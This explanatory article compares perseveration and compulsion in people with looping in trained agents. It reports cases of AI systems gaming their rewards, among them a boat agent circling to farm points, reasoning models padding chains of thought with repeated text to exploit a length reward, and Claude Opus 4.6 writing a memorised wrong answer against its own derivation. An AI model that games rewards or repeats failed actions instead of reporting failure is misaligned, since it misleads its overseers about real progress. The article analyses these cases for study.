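# Compulsive Repetition and Perseveration in Trained Agents

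## What looping, perseveration and compulsion mean

Trained agents are programs that learn their behaviour by imitating examples or by trial and error, instead of following rules a programmer wrote. They include game-playing programs, robot controllers and the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. All of these sometimes repeat an action, a sentence or a theme long after it has stopped helping. Engineers usually call this looping. Neurologists and psychologists, who have described similar behaviour in people since the nineteenth century, call it perseveration or compulsion, terms that imply more about what has gone wrong.

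Suppose a coding agent has to install a software package, but the name is misspelt in its instructions. It sends the install command, and the install fails because no package of that name exists. The agent keeps sending the same command and getting the same error, ten times in all, until its budget runs out. A single search would have found the correct name.

The ten commands form a loop, which is a stretch of behaviour in which the same text, action or short cycle of actions recurs without progress on the task. The term does not imply a cause. Perseveration is narrower and means continuing a response after feedback or changed circumstances have made it useless. The coding agent was perseverating because the first reply already contained the reason the second attempt would fail. If the server had instead replied that it was busy, and it answered half of all requests, at least one of ten tries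 would get through 99.9% of the time, so repeating the request would be sensible and would not count as perseveration. The coding agent lacked disengagement, which means stopping, changing approach or reporting failure when further attempts are not worthwhile.

*Perseveration Found in a Human Drawing Task* (2014) distinguishes three forms of clinical perseveration: giving an earlier answer to a new question, staying stuck in one kind of activity, and prolonging a movement that should have ended. *We Move or Are We Moved?* (Virameteekul and Bhidayasiri, 2022) gives an example of the third, in which a patient asked to draw one loop keeps drawing loops.

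Compulsion differs from perseveration. Someone who goes back a sixth time to check a front door they know is locked has not missed any feedback. Virameteekul and Bhidayasiri list such checking among the compulsions of obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), which patients feel driven to perform in response to intrusive thoughts. The distinction matters in treating Huntington's disease, where both can occur. According to *Psychiatric symptoms of Huntington's disease* (2024), patients perseverate without being aware of it and mostly do not mind, while their families hear the same question for hours.

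A habit is a learned response that a situation triggers regardless of what the response currently brings. *Dorsal Striatal Circuits for Habits, Compulsions and Addictions* (Lipton, Gonzales and Citri, 2019) describes the standard test, outcome devaluation, in rodents. The experimenter trains an animal to perform an action for food, then devalues the food by letting the animal eat its fill or by pairing the food with something unpleasant. The animal then gets the chance to perform the action again, but no food arrives. An animal that was working for the food soon slows down, while one that was acting from habit carries on for much longer. Most habits are harmless, and people rely on them to get through the day.

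A stereotypy is a movement that recurs in a fixed form with no apparent goal, such as leg-shaking in people or pacing and circling in kennelled dogs. It can develop without ever being rewarded. Under the stricter of the two definitions below, it is a compulsion only if it conflicts with what the individual wants.

### Two senses of compulsion

Luigjes, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2019), in *Defining Compulsive Behavior*, searched the psychiatric literature for general definitions of compulsion and found nine original ones in 28 articles. Six of the nine mentioned repetition and five mentioned bad consequences. Three relied entirely on what an observer can see, so any behaviour that persists despite harm would count as compulsive.

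Luigjes and colleagues think this is too broad. They imagine a person who spends two hours a day flicking a light switch, enjoys it, and could stop at any time. They would not call this odd, repetitive behaviour compulsive, because the person feels no resistance to it. Their own definition requires repeated acts, a feeling that one has to perform them, and awareness that they do not serve one's overall goal. That awareness also separates compulsion from habit, which can occur without any conflict. Lipton and colleagues instead place compulsion at the far end of a scale that runs from goal-directed action through habit, and they identify it by persistence despite punishment.

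The word "compulsion" has two senses, persisting despite harm and acting against one's own judgement. George, Ahmed and Gilpin (2022) argue in *Are we compulsively chasing rainbows?* that addiction research has slid from one to the other. Laboratories commonly call a rat compulsive if it keeps working for a drug after the drug is paired with an electric shock to the feet. But the rat may feel the shock less than other rats do, the drug may dull the pain, or the rat may never have learned that its own action brings the shock. In two years of such studies, George and colleagues found that only about 46% had checked whether the animals differed in their sensitivity to the punishment, and none had checked whether they differed in learning what caused it. They recommend the clumsy but accurate description "persistent responding despite adverse consequences".

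Experiments with people show how much the unchecked explanations can matter. In *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity* (Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues, 2023), 167 participants clicked on two planets to earn points. After a while, 20% of clicks on one planet brought a pirate ship, which took a fifth of the player's points. Only 34 people worked out the connection and avoided that planet. Another 92 avoided it after an on-screen message explained the danger. The remaining 41 kept clicking on it, even though everyone had to pass a quiz on the message before playing on.

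Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues use "compulsive" to describe the behaviour of these 41 players, without making a claim about its cause. The players were probably not acting against their own judgement. Across this and two further experiments, such players kept blaming the harmless planet for attacks more than the others did, with or without a quiz. A follow-up study of 267 people in 24 countries, *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2025), found the same three groups, and a person's group predicted their behaviour six months later. Zeng and colleagues attribute the stubborn cases to a failure to integrate knowledge, valuation and choice. But most people who persisted in the 2023 experiment did so because they did not know what was hurting them.

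*Compulsivity Reveals a Novel Dissociation between Action and Confidence* (Vaghi, Luyckx and colleagues, 2017) gives a clearer example of actions diverging from judgement. In the study, 24 OCD patients and 25 controls placed a bucket on a ring to catch particles fired from the centre, and rated their confidence each time. The particles clustered around one spot, which occasionally moved. After a miss, patients moved the bucket an average of 52% of the way towards the last particle, compared with 31% for controls, but their confidence rose and fell just as the controls' did. The patients had apparently learned where the particles would land, then mostly ignored this when placing the bucket. The finding is not secure, because *Transdiagnostic compulsivity is associated with reduced reminder setting* (2025) reports no such gap between action and confidence on a different task and mentions two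 other recent failures to find one, though it acknowledges that its own sample may have been too small.

Compulsion means repetition that continues despite bad consequences or against the agent's own judgement, and anyone who applies the word to a machine has to specify which. Bad consequences are fairly easy to count, but it is harder to establish what the agent judged. A language model might write that a command cannot work and then send it anyway. This looks like the second sense, but it is debatable whether the written remark was a judgement that could have guided the action. There is also no agreed way to tell whether a program feels that it has to act.

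### Two tests of perseveration

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test dates from 1948. *Long-Term Cognitive Outcomes of Esketamine Nasal Spray in Treatment-Resistant Depression* (2025) describes a version in which the examiner lays out four cards, showing one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles. The patient takes more cards from a deck and matches each one to a card on the table. The correct rule may be colour, shape or number, but the examiner says only "correct" or "wrong" after each card. After ten correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning, for instance from colour to number. Everyone gets the next few cards wrong. Someone who keeps sorting by colour after repeatedly being told "wrong" is making perseverative errors.

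Scoring can be difficult because a correct response may also be perseverative. If the rule is now number and the patient draws a card with one red star, placing it under the single red triangle is correct, but a patient still sorting by colour would put it there too. Howlett and Moseley (2024), in *An improved diagrammatic procedure*, explain that such a response can count as perseverative if clear perseverative errors come before and after it. Scorers therefore wait until the test is over. Similarly, a single action seldom shows that an agent is perseverating, so one needs to look at the sequence around it.

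Probabilistic reversal learning adds noise to the feedback. In the version used in *Perseveration and Shifting in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (Apergis-Schoute, van der Flier and colleagues, 2023), participants chose between a red and a green stimulus. For 40 trials, one was correct 80% of the time and the other 20%, and then the odds swapped for another 40 trials. Because even the better option sometimes fails, a sensible learner switches only after several bad results. A learner can fail by staying too long after the reversal or by leaving a good option after one bad result.

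Staying too long can itself have two causes, and a small model separates them. Kanen, Ersche and colleagues (2019), in *Computational modelling reveals contrasting effects on reinforcement learning and cognitive flexibility*, fitted several models to choices on a similar task. In the simplest, each option has a learned value V, and every result moves the value of the chosen option a little:

V ← V + α(R − V)

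R is 1 after a reward and 0 otherwise, and α, the learning rate, sets how far one result moves the value. If an option worth 0.8 suddenly stops producing rewards and the alternative is worth 0.5, the first option's value drops below the alternative's after three failures when α is 0.2, and after ten when α is 0.05. The agent with the lower learning rate looks like it is perseverating, but it is only updating slowly.

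The other cause is choice stickiness, the tendency to repeat the last choice whatever its outcome. Kanen and colleagues' best-fitting model included a separate term for it. They found more stickiness than normal in people addicted to stimulants and less than normal in people with OCD, which is hard to reconcile with treating compulsion and perseveration as the same thing. Apergis-Schoute and colleagues found that OCD patients switched too readily on one task and too little on another. On the 80:20 task, they abandoned the better option too readily after the reversal. On a harder task with fixed rules, unmedicated patients kept following the old rule, but only when mistakes cost them money. *A cross-species assessment of behavioral flexibility in compulsive disorders* (2021) found no clear difference in reversal learning between compulsive people or mice and their controls. On this evidence,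 a diagnosis of a compulsive disorder does not predict how someone will do on a test of perseveration.

### How agents learn, and how language models run

The value rule above is a small piece of reinforcement learning, the method of training agents by trial and error. At each step the agent takes an action and the training program returns a number, the reward. The rule by which the agent chooses its next action is its policy, and training adjusts the policy so that it collects more reward in total. The value of a situation is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, and most methods discount rewards that come later:

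value = expected sum of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 20 points that arrives ten steps after the next reward is worth about 7 now, while one point at every step forever is worth 10. The designers' real aim is part of this sum only if they have managed to write it into the rewards.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again, so what the model has written influences what it writes next. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature zero, known as greedy decoding, the software always picks the most likely token.

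Most of a model's training is imitation, in which it learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Developers may also train a smaller student model on the outputs of a larger teacher model, which is called distillation. Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model produces answers, an automatic checker or a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Reasoning models, which are trained largely in this way, write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To turn a model into an agent, developers wrap it in a harness, the software that calls the model repeatedly, runs its tools and controls when it stops.

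A deployed language model normally receives no reward while it runs, and its parameters, the numbers that training adjusted, stay fixed. A rat pressing a lever, by contrast, keeps learning from every press. The coding agent therefore received no reward for its ten commands, and if reward explains its loop, it is reward from earlier training. An error message reaches the agent only as more text, and changes its next action only if earlier training taught it to respond to such text.

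Four explanations could account for the coding agent's behaviour, and more than one may be true. Training may have rewarded the repetition. This would be a case of reward misspecification, in which the training signal scores an unwanted behaviour above the one the designers wanted. The agent may have learned its task imperfectly and repeat itself where it has learned nothing better, even though no reward favoured repetition. Learning may have gone wrong in the way that dopamine theories describe for addiction, through a distortion of the reward prediction error, which is the difference between the reward received or newly expected and the reward previously expected. Finally, the task and the harness may have given the agent no way to stop, for example by requiring another command after every failure and providing no way to report that the package could not be found.

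## Rewards that make going in circles pay

An agent may loop because of a mistake in its reward rather than a failure to learn. If a short cycle of actions collects more reward than finishing the job, repeating the cycle is the correct solution to the problem as the designers wrote it.

### When a lap is worth more than the goal

Suppose an agent can go round a lap of k steps, earning r points at the end of each lap, for as long as it likes. Alternatively, it can walk d steps to a goal that pays R points once and ends the episode, meaning one run of the task. With a discount of γ for every step, the two options are worth:

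circling = rγᵏ + rγ²ᵏ + rγ³ᵏ + … = rγᵏ / (1 − γᵏ)

goal = Rγᵈ

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99, a ten-step lap earns 1 point, and finishing at a goal 50 steps away earns 5. Circling indefinitely is then worth about 9.5 and going to the goal about 3.0. (Leaving the very next reward undiscounted would scale both values equally.) The agent should therefore keep circling unless the designer raises the reward for the goal above about 15.6 points. A designer who forgets that the agent can repeat the lap may think the original rewards clearly favor finishing.

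Making the agent more far-sighted does not reliably help. With γ at 0.999, the goal must be worth about 105 points to outweigh circling, because distant laps count for nearly as much as early ones. With γ at 0.9, it must be worth about 104, because a reward 50 steps away is almost worthless. A time limit helps only if it is short. In a 100-step episode, the agent can complete ten laps, which are worth about 6.0, still more than the goal.

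The agent keeps circling only because it can earn the point again on every lap. If it could earn the point only once, circling would be worth 0.9 and the agent would head for the goal.

### The bicycle, the boat and the television

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) describe an early example in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. In the balancing stage, they only penalised the agent for falling over. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, reports that the agent fell about 500 times on average before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds. For the second stage, Randløv and Alstrøm first rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.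 Each circle earned a net reward because the agent gained reward while approaching the goal and lost none while moving away.

In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) reduces the problem to a row of four positions leading to a goal worth 100 points. The agent loses 1 point for every step and gains a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction, so a step forward and a step back together gain it 1 point. With no discounting and no time limit, an agent that shuttles back and forth eventually collects more points than any agent that finishes.

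OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. The game does not directly reward progress round the course, but the researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than anyone could score by completing the course normally. The example is unusually clear because the researchers could compare scores from the loop with scores from the intended behaviour.

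Curiosity bonuses can create a similar trap. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained a model to predict what an agent would observe next, and gave the agent a larger bonus when the prediction was worse. As a place becomes familiar, the predictions improve and the bonus fades, which makes new places more attractive. In a maze of nine rooms with a single reward in the farthest one, agents without the bonus never found the goal, while those with the bonus typically learned to reach it every time.

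Burda and colleagues then added a television to the maze, along with an action that switched it to a random channel. Suppose the television picks one of 16 images with equal probability. Even a perfect predictor can give the correct image a probability p of only 1/16, so if the bonus is −ln p, each switch earns about 2.8, however long the agent has been watching. The agent can therefore keep collecting the bonus by repeating a single action. The television drastically slowed learning, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

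OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* compares the trapped agent to a gambler at a slot machine and proposes a different bonus. The agent's predictor has to reproduce the output of a second neural network, whose random parameters never change. That network always gives the same output for a given image, so the predictor can learn the output for an image it has seen many times, and the bonus for looking at that image gradually disappears.

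### Bonuses that cancel out around a loop

The bicycle's reward for riding towards the goal was a shaping reward, an extra reward meant to guide the agent while it learns. Designers need shaping rewards because agents can reach the real goal too rarely to learn from it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) gives the example of *NetHack*, a dungeon game. Agents win so rarely that a reward for winning alone would teach them nothing, so researchers commonly train them on the game's score, which counts monsters killed, gold collected and levels descended.

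Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses a designer can add without changing the best policy. The designer first gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential. This can be any number, but a useful choice is an estimate of how promising the situation is. When the agent moves from s to a new situation s′, it receives the bonus

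F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is the discounted change in potential. It works like a payment for climbing a hill combined with a charge for coming down again.

Places A, B and C have potentials of 0, 3 and 6, and an agent travels from A to B to C and back to A. A simple bonus gives the agent 3 points for each step forward and subtracts nothing for the return. The table compares this bonus with the potential-based bonus when γ is 0.9, discounting each reward to the start of the lap.

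| Step | Simple bonus, discounted | Potential-based bonus | Potential-based bonus, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 3.00 | 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7 | 2.70 |
| B to C | 2.70 | 0.9 × 6 − 3 = 2.4 | 2.16 |
| C to A | 0.00 | 0.9 × 0 − 6 = −6.0 | −4.86 |
| Whole lap | 5.70 | | 0.00 |

The simple bonus makes every lap profitable. The potential-based bonus takes back on the last step exactly what it paid on the first two.

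An agent that starts at B collects a total bonus of −3 whether it circles forever or goes straight to a goal with a potential of 0, so the −3 is not a penalty for looping. In the sum of discounted bonuses along any route, each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These cancel, leaving only −Φ of the starting point, provided the potential is zero wherever an episode can end. Since every policy starting from the same place gets the same total, the bonus cannot make one policy better than another.

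Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows something more about the environment, any other kind of added bonus may make a worse policy earn the most reward. They traced several known failures of shaping to bonuses that broke the rule. In Klassen's row of positions, suppose the simple bonus is replaced with one based on a potential that rises by 3 at each position. A step forward and a step back then lose 2 points in total, the usual penalty for two steps, instead of gaining 1.

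A bonus that cannot change the best policy can still change how quickly an agent finds it. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for several common learning methods, adding the bonus has the same effect on learning as using the potentials as the agent's initial value estimates. Later experience can correct these estimates if they are wrong.

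Under the theorem, a potential-based bonus preserves the best policy for the original reward, even if that reward is flawed. DeepMind (2020) presents the CoastRunners targets as a shaping reward that was not potential-based and so changed the best policy. This is fair if the original reward was for finishing the race quickly, but the agent was trained on the game's own score. Adding a potential-based bonus to that score would have left circling in the lagoon just as rewarding as before. To stop the circling, the designers would have had to replace the points for targets with a reward for finishing.

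### Loops in recent agents

The same mistake still occurs. In *Sight Over Site*, Kuhlmann, Wolfram and colleagues (2025) trained a robot in simulation to find a position from which it could see a given target. During training, the robot often rotated on the spot until it ran out of time. They attributed this to a reward for facing the target, which gave the robot up to 0.2 points at every step, even if it stayed in place.

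Another reward gave the robot 2.5 points for each metre it moved closer to the best viewpoint and took away 2.5 points for each metre it moved away. Apart from the discount, this reward is a change in potential, so a robot that went back and forth would gain nothing from it. The robot got the facing reward for being in a good position, so it could collect that reward again without doing anything new. Kuhlmann and colleagues kept the facing reward but added a penalty of 0.5 points a step for staying within about nine centimetres of the same spot for more than three steps. With the existing penalty of 0.05 points a step, a robot that stood still facing the target now lost at least 0.35 points a step.

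A learned reward function can contain the same error without anyone having written it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained on Atari games in 2018 using learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to use a ladder to get to a key. The learned function gave reward at the top of the ladder because the real reward was close by, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In *Private Eye*, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, collecting learned reward that the game itself did not give. A potential-based bonus would reward the agent for reaching the top of the ladder and penalize it for climbing down. The learned function instead counted the expectation of future reward as reward, so the agent could keep collecting it by staying there.

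Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *ViStep-RL*, tested how much this distinction matters. Their agents had to work through a series of images, gathering evidence for a set of subgoals. One version was rewarded at every step for the share of subgoals currently met. Another was rewarded only for changes in that share, so losing a subgoal and regaining it added no net reward. On 500 test tasks, the agent rewarded for changes completed 25.8%, the agent rewarded at every step completed 22.6%, and an agent with no reward for progress completed 23.8%. The study measured completed tasks and did not count loops, so it shows that rewarding the same progress repeatedly worked less well than rewarding changes, but not that the agents went in circles.

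Language-model agents that work through web pages or repair code also receive rewards for intermediate steps. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training such models, warns that if filling in a form field earns a point by itself, the model learns to fill in fields repeatedly and never submits the form. It recommends rewarding steps only when the agent also achieves the real goal. An endless loop then earns nothing, but an agent could still add unnecessary steps to a successful run to earn more points unless each field counts only once.

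*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes a case closer to the coding agent that kept sending the same install command. Part of the reward depends on a second language model, which judges whether the agent has worked in the desired way, for instance by trying again after each attempted fix. An agent can earn this part of the reward by running the same test command several times without fixing anything. *Lean4AgenticRL* therefore adds an automatic check that deducts a point from a step for faults such as consecutive repetition or a command that does nothing. The check never awards points, so the agent cannot exploit it to gain reward.

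Designers could avoid this by rewarding only the final outcome. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) argues that such rewards are harder to exploit because they offer fewer openings. But outcome-only rewards bring back the problem shaping was meant to solve, since an agent that almost never succeeds gets almost nothing to learn from.

### Showing that the loop pays

Reward can explain a loop only if the agent earns reward by looping, so anyone who offers this explanation has to identify that reward. This was easy for the boat because the score was on the screen. Other cases take some arithmetic, and the result may not fit the explanation as neatly.

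The rotating robot's rewards can be estimated by assuming that the published reward values already applied when it was rotating, and by ignoring discounting. A robot that faced its target for 99 steps would receive about 15 points after the penalty for each step, then lose 10 for running out of time, leaving about 5. A robot that reached a good viewpoint would receive 10 points for success and about 5 more for the approach, since the average route was 2.1 metres long. Finishing therefore scored about three times as many points as staying put, but a collision lost the robot 10 points and ended the episode. On these figures, staying put was the better choice only for a robot with less than about a 60% chance of reaching the viewpoint safely. Both the reward for facing the target and the robot's poor navigation therefore help explain the rotation.

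Stopping a loop with a penalty does not show that a reward caused it. *PokeRL* (2026), which trains an agent to play *Pokémon Red*, deducts reward when the agent visits the same tile more than three times, and deducts more after five visits. It also penalises repetitive patterns in the last 20 actions, such as alternating between two buttons. A large enough penalty could suppress a loop whether it had been earning reward or had persisted because the agent had learned nothing better. Removing the suspected reward and training again is a more informative test. If the loop disappears, the reward was probably sustaining it, and if the loop remains, something else must be.

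Ng and colleagues' theorem has a similar limit. It guarantees that a potential-based bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, but not that an agent will find the best policy, so an agent trained on a flawless reward can still go in circles if it has learned too little.

For the coding agent, the evidence would have to come from its training. If its trainers rewarded persistence, for example by using a judge that checks for repeated attempts, running the same command ten times could have scored well. If they rewarded only successful installations, ten failed attempts would have earned nothing. Stopping after the first failure to report the misspelt name would also have earned nothing, so the reward would not have favoured either behaviour.

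## Repetition traced to a reward signal in language models

Usually only a language model's developers can trace its repetition to a reward, because the evidence is in its training. Developers have described three cases in some detail, and the link between reward and repetition is less direct in each case than in the one before. Small reasoning models were rewarded for longer outputs and lengthened them by repeating text. ChatGPT developed a habit of mentioning goblins because of a reward meant to encourage a playful style. Claude Opus 4.6 was rewarded in training for a wrong answer, and kept writing that answer while working out the right one.

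### Padding for a length reward

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, studied how to train small models to reason at length. They used distillation to teach Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the long chains of thought of a larger reasoning model. They then applied reinforcement learning on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, at first giving 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. The chains of thought grew until many exceeded the model's output limit. These responses were cut off before they reached an answer and earned no points, so accuracy in training collapsed.

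The team responded by making the reward depend on length. Correct answers always scored more than wrong ones, and short correct answers scored more than long ones. Among wrong answers, however, long attempts scored better than short ones, because the team wanted the model to think for longer about problems it was likely to get wrong. A model that writes L tokens out of a maximum of M receives

reward = e + ½(s − e)(1 + cos(πL / M))

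Here s is the reward for an answer of almost no length, and e is the reward for one that stops just short of the limit. For correct answers s was 2 and e was 1. For wrong answers s was −10 and e was 0. A model that reached the limit lost 10 points. With the experiment's limit of 14,336 tokens, the formula gives these rewards:

| Tokens written | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.95 | −9.53 |
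| 7,168 | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| 12,000 | 1.06 | −0.64 |
| 14,336 (limit) | −10 | −10 |

A model that is going to get the problem wrong can raise its score by nearly 9 points by writing 12,000 tokens instead of 2,000. A model that is going to get it right loses less than 1 point by doing the same. If p is the chance of being right, and the extra text does not change that chance, padding pays whenever

8.9(1 − p) > 0.89p

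This holds for any p below 10/11, or about 91%. The threshold is the same for any two lengths below the limit, because the score for a wrong answer changes ten times as much with length as the score for a correct one. The reward therefore favoured longer answers unless the model was nearly certain to solve the problem.

Yeo and colleagues intended the extra tokens to contain extra reasoning, but the reward formula only counts them. Copying an earlier passage is an easier way to fill several thousand tokens than finding a new approach. With enough training, the model lengthened its chains of thought on hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. It also used the word "alternatively", which usually introduces a new approach, less and less often.

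To counter this, the team added a penalty for repetition. When the model repeated a sequence of 40 tokens that had already appeared in the text, it lost 0.05 points for each token of the repeat. Before discounting, the model would lose 50 points for copying a 1,000-token passage, while it could gain at most 10 from extra length. The team discounted this penalty more steeply than the main reward, so that it fell mostly on the repeated tokens and those shortly before them. The model wrote shorter chains of thought and scored better on test problems than in a training run with the same length reward but no penalty.

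The pattern of the repetition suggests that the length reward caused it, though the penalty's success does not show this. Yeo and colleagues found that the model padded more when its accuracy in training was low, and the formula rewards padding most when a correct answer is unlikely. They also tried a reward that rose from 0 to 10 points as a correct answer got longer, and the chains of thought grew explosively even with the repetition penalty in place. No run removed only the length reward. The early runs, which gave 1 point for a correct answer, come close, but chains of thought grew in those too, so growing length alone does not reveal a length reward.

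In the same experiments, a different reward setting led the model to abandon useful approaches instead of repeating useless passages. The team discounted the reward for correctness by a factor of 0.99 per token, so steps 1,000 tokens before the end of a solution got almost no credit for its success. The model then wrote "alternatively" more often and dropped one approach after another before any could work. It scored 47.9% on a standard set of 500 problems, compared with 57.8% when the correctness reward was not discounted and 50.4% before any reinforcement learning.

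Other groups have met the same problem. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models exploited rewards designed to encourage long responses. It also describes a reward for the number of reasoning actions in a solution, capped to stop models from inflating the count. *Gazal-R1* (2025) describes a medical model that repeated phrases to raise a length-based score. The remedy was to deduct points when too small a share of an answer's three-word sequences were distinct. If a model writes a sentence of 12 different words ten times in a row, only about 10% of its three-word sequences are distinct. This check is stricter than one for runs of 40 tokens, but it needs a threshold because ordinary prose also reuses short phrases.

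### Goblins from a reward for playfulness

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and the company began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to check for them too. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company did not find this especially alarming at the time.

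Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and this time the team found where they were concentrated. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, Nerdy, instructed the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. On those figures, the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as the average response without that personality.

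The instruction could explain part of this, since a request for playful language invites odd metaphors. But the habit had been growing from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training. It had a reward for the Nerdy personality that scored a model's practice answers by how well they fit the intended style. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare practice answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The Nerdy reward scored the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the creatures had no effect on the score.

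OpenAI does not say how large the difference in score was, but a small one could have been enough, because its effect builds up over rounds of training.

The reward applied only when the model was playing the Nerdy personality, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared outside it. To find out why, the team tracked how often the model mentioned the creatures during training, with and without the Nerdy instruction. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion, though the rate without the instruction started much lower. A model uses the same parameters whichever personality the user has chosen, so adjusting them to produce more goblins in one setting can produce more in others.

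This is good evidence of transfer, but something else could have raised both rates. Training a second copy of the model without the Nerdy reward would have been a stronger test. OpenAI does not report doing this, and says only that the evidence taken together suggests transfer.

Reusing the model's own answers could then entrench the habit. OpenAI describes this in five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
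2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses the word more often in its practice answers.
4. Developers include some of those answers in the examples for supervised fine-tuning, a stage in which a model learns by imitation.
5. The model trained on those examples produces the word still more readily.

The fourth step matters most for tracing a cause. Once the words are in the examples, a model can learn them by imitation, without being rewarded for mentioning creatures. The examples do not show which personality produced them unless the developers keep the original instruction attached.

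GPT-5.5 shows what followed. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.5 never launched with it, but GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. Its training had started before the team found the cause. When they searched its fine-tuning examples, they found many containing "goblin" and "gremlin", along with unusual numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

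The company has since removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. For GPT-5.5, it relied on an instruction in the Codex prompt. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice and banned mention of the creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. Such an instruction can suppress the habit, but it doesn't change the parameters that produce it.

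It is hard to say whether the repetition stopped when the reward was removed. GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures less after OpenAI withdrew the personality, but this also removed the instruction that prompted the mentions, so the drop does not show what removing only the reward would have done. GPT-5.5 kept the habit without the personality, but OpenAI does not say how much of its training took place before the reward was removed. Later models trained without either the reward or the creature words would show whether the two changes together were enough, but not which of them mattered. A separate question, discussed later, is whether a habit that outlasts its reward still counts against that reward.

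The goblin mentions also differ from the loops described so far because the repetition appears only across thousands of conversations. A single mention is harmless, and nobody reading one conversation would see a fault. The model cannot see its other conversations while writing one, so it had no feedback to ignore and was not perseverating. OpenAI's ordinary evaluations did not reveal the habit either. The company found it because people complained and someone counted the words.

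### Answer thrashing

The clearest example of a model writing a different answer from the one it derived is in Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the company's report on its tests of the model. In one training transcript, the model was finding the area of a triangle. It reached the equation −½S = −12, which gives S = 24, but wrote 48. It flagged the mistake, derived 24 again, and wrote 48 again. It wrote in capital letters that it had just typed 48, suggested that a demon had possessed it, and said it would answer 48 because its fingers were possessed. Its final answer correctly derived 24 in one line and gave the area as 48 in the next.

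Anthropic calls this switching back and forth between two candidate answers "answer thrashing", and often saw it on problems where the answer key used in training was wrong. Here the correct area was 24 but the key listed 48, so training had rewarded the model more for answering 48. By the time of this transcript, the model appeared to have memorised the rewarded answer while still being able to calculate the right one.

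A simple calculation shows how the two could produce a loop. Suppose that each time the model is about to state the area, it has a 90% chance of writing the memorised 48 and a 10% chance of writing the calculated 24. On average it will write 48 nine times before its first 24. It can recognise each mistake, but if doing so leaves the probabilities unchanged, the next attempt will probably fail too. Even after writing 24 once, the model could write 48 again when it states the area in its final answer.

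Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity down into features, which are patterns that tend to appear with a particular concept or output. An attribution graph shows which features contributed to a given word. For the answer "48", the graph led back to a feature that promotes writing 48, which was already active while the model was reading the problem. The researchers then applied an activation oracle, a tool that describes internal activity in words, to a token from the same problem statement, and it produced the phrase "the standard answer is 48".

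The source of 48 appeared before the working began, which supports memorisation, since a slip in the algebra should have appeared during the working. However, this evidence comes from a single transcript, and Anthropic does not report switching the feature off to see whether the thrashing stopped.

The faulty reward explains why the model wrote 48, but not why it kept going back and forth. A model that did what earned the most reward would have written 48 once. The thrashing could have been reinforced by accident. When trainers score only the final answer, a good score tends to make everything in the transcript more likely, including pointless steps. A long back-and-forth that ended in 48 would have received the same credit as a direct answer. Anthropic does not report testing whether this happened.

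This case comes closer to compulsion in the stricter sense, acting against one's own judgement, than a coding agent that repeats a failed command. The model stated that the answer was 24, and its calculation sometimes did determine what it wrote, so its judgement could affect its output, but here a memorised answer, 48, overrode it. The definition by Luigjes and colleagues would also require that the model felt driven to write 48, which is a separate question.

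### A broader cause than wrong answer keys

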